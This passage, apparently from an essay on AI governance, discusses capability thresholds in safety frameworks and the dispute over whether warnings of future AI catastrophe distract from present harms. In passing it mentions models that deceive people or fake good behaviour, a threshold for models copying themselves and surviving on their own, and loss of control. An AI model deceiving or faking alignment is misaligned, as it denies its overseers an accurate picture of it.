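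Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, four months before announcing that it had met the threshold. Under the July version, AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress steady while other things slow it down. This may be a reasonable clarification, because Anthropic wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. But Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to alter or ignore a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold.

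*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends this complaint by arguing that such rules, if written in 2020, might well have required a pause once models appeared to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have now done these things or come close, and development has continued.

Some old thresholds were probably wrong, though. In 2024 Anthropic decided that reaching its original threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not call for stronger safeguards. A company may change a threshold because it has learned something or because it wants to avoid an expense, and outsiders can't easily tell which. California's law helps a little by requiring large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework.

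### Starting before the threshold

Safeguards take time to build, so work on them has to start before a model reaches the threshold. One safeguard Anthropic planned for its automated-research threshold was an in-house method of finding ways around its protections that would outperform the hundreds of outsiders it paid to do the same. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it set this goal on 19 February 2026 and reached it on 6 October. The work took seven and a half months and finished five weeks before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. If Anthropic had started on the day of the announcement, the same work would have lasted until late June 2027.

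Setting a warning line below the dangerous level can give a developer time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold safety margin in effective computing power, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of methods. How long the margin lasts depends on the speed of progress. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months, which is long enough to build a safeguard that takes seven and a half months. If it grows 81-fold a year, the margin lasts about five months, which is too short to build the same safeguard. Anthropic stopped requiring the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

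A waiting period avoids the measurement problem because it applies to every new leading model, whatever its score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself, alongside risk assessments, audits and resident outside evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. However, even 90 days is less than half the time the in-house testing method took.

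Thresholds therefore set when a developer or government must have a safeguard ready, but not when to start building it. The EU's Code of Practice allows for this by requiring signatories to estimate when they will first have a model beyond the highest risk level they have reached so far. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

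## The dispute over whether future risks distract from present harms

A capability threshold lets people support the same rule even if they disagree about when it will apply, but many of these people have argued for ten years about which problems deserve attention at all. The AI ethics camp works mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, while the AI safety camp works mainly on catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. Critics, many of them in AI ethics, say that talk of catastrophe makes present harms harder to fix.

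### The quarrel from 2016 to 2023

Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of her examples was racial bias in software that assessed criminals, which led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. In *Nature* the same year, she and Ryan Calo warned that misguided fears about AI could divert resources.

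Baum (2016) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody had to choose between addressing future risks and present harms. An army wants a drone to kill terrorists without harming civilians, and everyone would want a superintelligence that was built to trade shares to do so without attacking people. In both cases a machine might do unwanted damage while pursuing some other goal, so research on avoiding such side effects could help with both.

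In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traced the split to the failure of early predictions of human-level AI. Most researchers then turned to narrow programs, and many came to think they would lose respectability if they talked about advanced machines. He noted a similar dispute in nanotechnology.

The dispute intensified in 2023. In May, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes the editorial. In September, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) warned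 governments against spending too much of their limited time on speculative dangers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later agreed that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

### What each side accuses the other of

The distraction claim holds that when a possible catastrophe gets more attention, present harms get less attention, money or regulation than they otherwise would have. The effects on attention, money and regulation need separate tests, because newspapers, foundations and parliaments make their choices in different ways.

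A drop in present harms' share of attention does not prove that talk of future risks distracts from them. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a year, 80 of them on present harms. Talk of extinction then makes AI a bigger subject, and the next year the newspaper runs 200 stories about AI, 100 of them on present harms. The share has dropped from 80% to 50%, but readers get 20 more stories about present harms. That increase doesn't rule out distraction either, because without the talk of extinction the newspaper might have run 120 stories on present harms.

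Even if critics prove that concern about future risks diverts attention from present harms, the diversion could be a good thing. A fire service, for example, may be right to move an inspector from garden sheds to a chemical plant. Critics therefore also have to argue that the neglected harms matter more than the risks people are trying to reduce.

The opposite charge is that present harms are trivial beside a catastrophe. Baum traces it to the principle that all lives count equally, including those of the many people who may live in the future. He finds it ironic that the same principle leads other people to oppose racial bias. In his account, people focused on catastrophe weigh advanced AI against nuclear war and global warming, not against biased software. If so, most of the money for AI safety may come from budgets that would never have funded AI ethics.

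The charge that future risks distract from present harms doesn't depend on counting future generations. Even if only the about 8 billion people alive today count, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But someone has to show that a particular project reduces the chance by that much, and nobody can measure that, whereas a court can check whether a lender has stopped rejecting people unfairly.

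Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a more practical complaint about AI ethics, which is that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague for engineers to build into a model. This complaint is reasonable when applied to instructions for engineers, but it has less force against ethics researchers who want new laws, since a law can give a rejected applicant the right to appeal without specifying anything about the model.

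### Testing the claim on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that future risks draw attention away from present harms. Their three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

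Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of *immediate* harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
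|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (5-point scale) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (10-point scale) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (10-point scale) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance, so the table uses their results corrected for multiple testing. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The reported p-value for that experiment implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42.

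The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss bias or job loss, but weaker evidence about the effects of a year of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas editors have limited space on the front page. Hoes put the result carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A commentary on the study, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments did not test what legislators or funders do.

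People who fear catastrophe may have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They found that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Laws, grants and searches after May 2023

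Governments' actions in the months after the May 2023 statement give mixed evidence on whether talk of extinction pushed present harms off the agenda. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four discussions about risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and existing international talks were better places to deal with harms such as bias. That division of labour is reasonable as long as those other bodies act, but otherwise it distracts from present harms.

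Foundations kept funding work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the May statement.

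Google searches show no general decline either. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, more interest in existential risk went with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, but with less in copyright and slightly less in "AI ethics". Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The estimates are reliable only if nothing outside the model drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely, since a single scandal could prompt both.

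These figures cover a short period and cannot show how much present harms would have received without the alarm about extinction. They also leave out government research budgets and regulators' staff time, where a trade-off seems more likely because the totals are fixed for a year or more.

### Researchers who seldom work together

Roytburg and Miller looked for the division in research. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers stayed within one camp. The figure would have been about 50% if these authors had chosen collaborators without regard to camp.

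The division is less complete than the 83.1% figure suggests. Judging by the keyword test, 51% of these authors had written about both subjects. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are exactly consistent with each other if every collaboration involving such an author is excluded. If Roytburg and Miller calculated them this way, the 83.1% covers only collaborations among the roughly half of authors who had written about just one subject.

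Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link the two groups. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore has little to do with the dispute, since any such network has a few people who write papers with many others.

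This evidence doesn't test the distraction claim. Two groups can ignore each other while both grow, and the nearly equal numbers of papers don't suggest that safety research has crowded out ethics research. A count of published papers also can't show what ethics researchers would have done with more money.

### Lobbying, the missing test

The most worrying version of the distraction claim is about what companies say to governments. O'Shaughnessy gives two examples from 2023. AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. He thinks this limit reflected lobbying by companies such as OpenAI and largely excused them from dealing with faults in products they were already selling. In Congress, Sam Altman proposed licences for AI but said they were "not for what these models are capable of today". According to O'Shaughnessy,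 Altman brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

A company could gain from this even if no voter became less worried about bias, so Hoes and Gilardi's results are not evidence against it. However, the examples don't show what the White House would otherwise have obtained. The companies might have refused any commitment on privacy, in which case the public lost nothing from the talk of future models. The exemption was also temporary, because the leading models of 2026 are all more powerful than those of mid-2023.

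The companies' interests differ. Altman signed the extinction statement, while Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate problems. Either position could suit a company that wanted to avoid a particular rule.

Few people have assembled the records needed to test properly whether future risks distract from present harms. Researchers could compare drafts of a bill from before and after companies met its sponsors, to see whether the later drafts dropped duties on existing products while adding duties on future ones. They could also follow an agency's budget to see whether a new safety office took staff from civil rights enforcement or brought in new money.

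### Proposals to reconcile the camps

Baum wanted to replace the two camps with "societalists", who would develop AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. People worried about bias and people worried about superintelligence would then be on the same side. Together they could persuade more researchers to care about AI's effects, study how to make any AI more beneficial, and press for better policy. Baum accepted that societalists would still argue about which effects mattered most. His choice of intellectualists as the opponent now looks dated, though, because the main pressure to build more capable AI comes from companies that expect to profit from it.

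Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called the divide a mistake because the two sets of issues are connected in many ways. Their argument gives researchers a reason to read each other's work, but accepting it requires them to change their minds about how the problems relate. The "incompletely theorized agreement" of Stix and Maas requires less, since people keep their opposing reasons. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher suggested in 2023 separating judgements about particular risks from the politics of risk. Someone could then accept that a danger is real and still object to how a company uses it.

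Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined how the camps treat each other. They distinguish four approaches: trying to discredit the other camp, ignoring it, sharing conferences with it while pursuing separate agendas, and working on shared problems while stating disagreements openly. They used a language model to score more than 3,500 papers. The model placed 95.4% in the group that ignores the other camp. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 shared conferences but pursued separate agendas, 59 worked on shared problems, and 32 tried to discredit the other camp, 26 of which came from AI ethics.

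Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers, though it may be common in newspapers or on social media. The 95.4% is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe ignoring the other camp as a deliberate refusal, but a paper about a biased hospital algorithm may leave out extinction because it is irrelevant. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers, their agreement with the model was modest at first and became substantial only after they reviewed the model's explanations in the disputed cases, which may have drawn them towards its answers.

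Their evidence of overlap is more useful. Safety and ethics researchers both study how to explain a model's decisions, and both find that many tests do not measure what they are meant to. Both also study how to make systems follow human values, though ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values. A joint project could study safeguards that conflict. For example, some methods of reducing toxic language have made models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups, so a safety team that never spoke to an ethics team could cause the harm the ethics team was trying to prevent.

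Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not examine lobbying or private funding, although they say these may be the main causes of confrontation. Shared research would not remove those causes. The two researchers also warn that people may cite the other camp's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

### Whether the quarrel is about dates

Agreement on when superintelligence will arrive would affect how urgent the dispute feels, but would not end it. If everyone learned that superintelligence would arrive in 2100, some safety researchers would lose interest in AI, but on Baum's account many would turn to nuclear war or another global danger rather than to biased loan decisions. If everyone learned that it would arrive in 2030, critics who had thought it impossible would have to take it more seriously. They could still doubt that it would kill anyone, and they would still object if a company used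 the prospect of superintelligence to avoid questions about privacy.

Much of the disagreement is about evidence, which falls under certainty, one of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines two publications that predicted disaster within about a decade, which is not a distant date. He examines each step of their argument, from rapidly self-improving AI to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) finds a deeper disagreement about what counts as evidence. Some researchers test a model in isolation, while others think its behaviour can be understood only together with the people and institutions that use it.

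New facts can narrow a disagreement about evidence. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has been much harder to call loss of control purely speculative, though extinction is still purely speculative. A safety researcher could likewise take present harms more seriously if someone showed that those harms were building towards a collapse, as Kasirzadeh has suggested they might.

The question of justice is harder to settle with facts. Extinction would kill everyone, whereas biased software mostly hurts people who are already at a disadvantage. If they are told to wait until the larger danger has passed, the harms to them may never be addressed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this complaint to poorer countries, arguing that neither camp's usual framing captures their situation. It cites Kenya, where organised misinformation was a serious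 problem before language models existed.

The camps also disagree about who should have power over AI. O'Shaughnessy worries that treating superintelligence as a security threat moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups have little say. The same disagreement arises over whether companies should publish their models' files. Many safety researchers fear what criminals could do with a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Some ethics researchers reply that if only a few companies hold the files, everyone else depends on those companies' prices and decisions. Both fears are reasonable, and they would conflict even if everyone agreed on when human-level AI would arrive.
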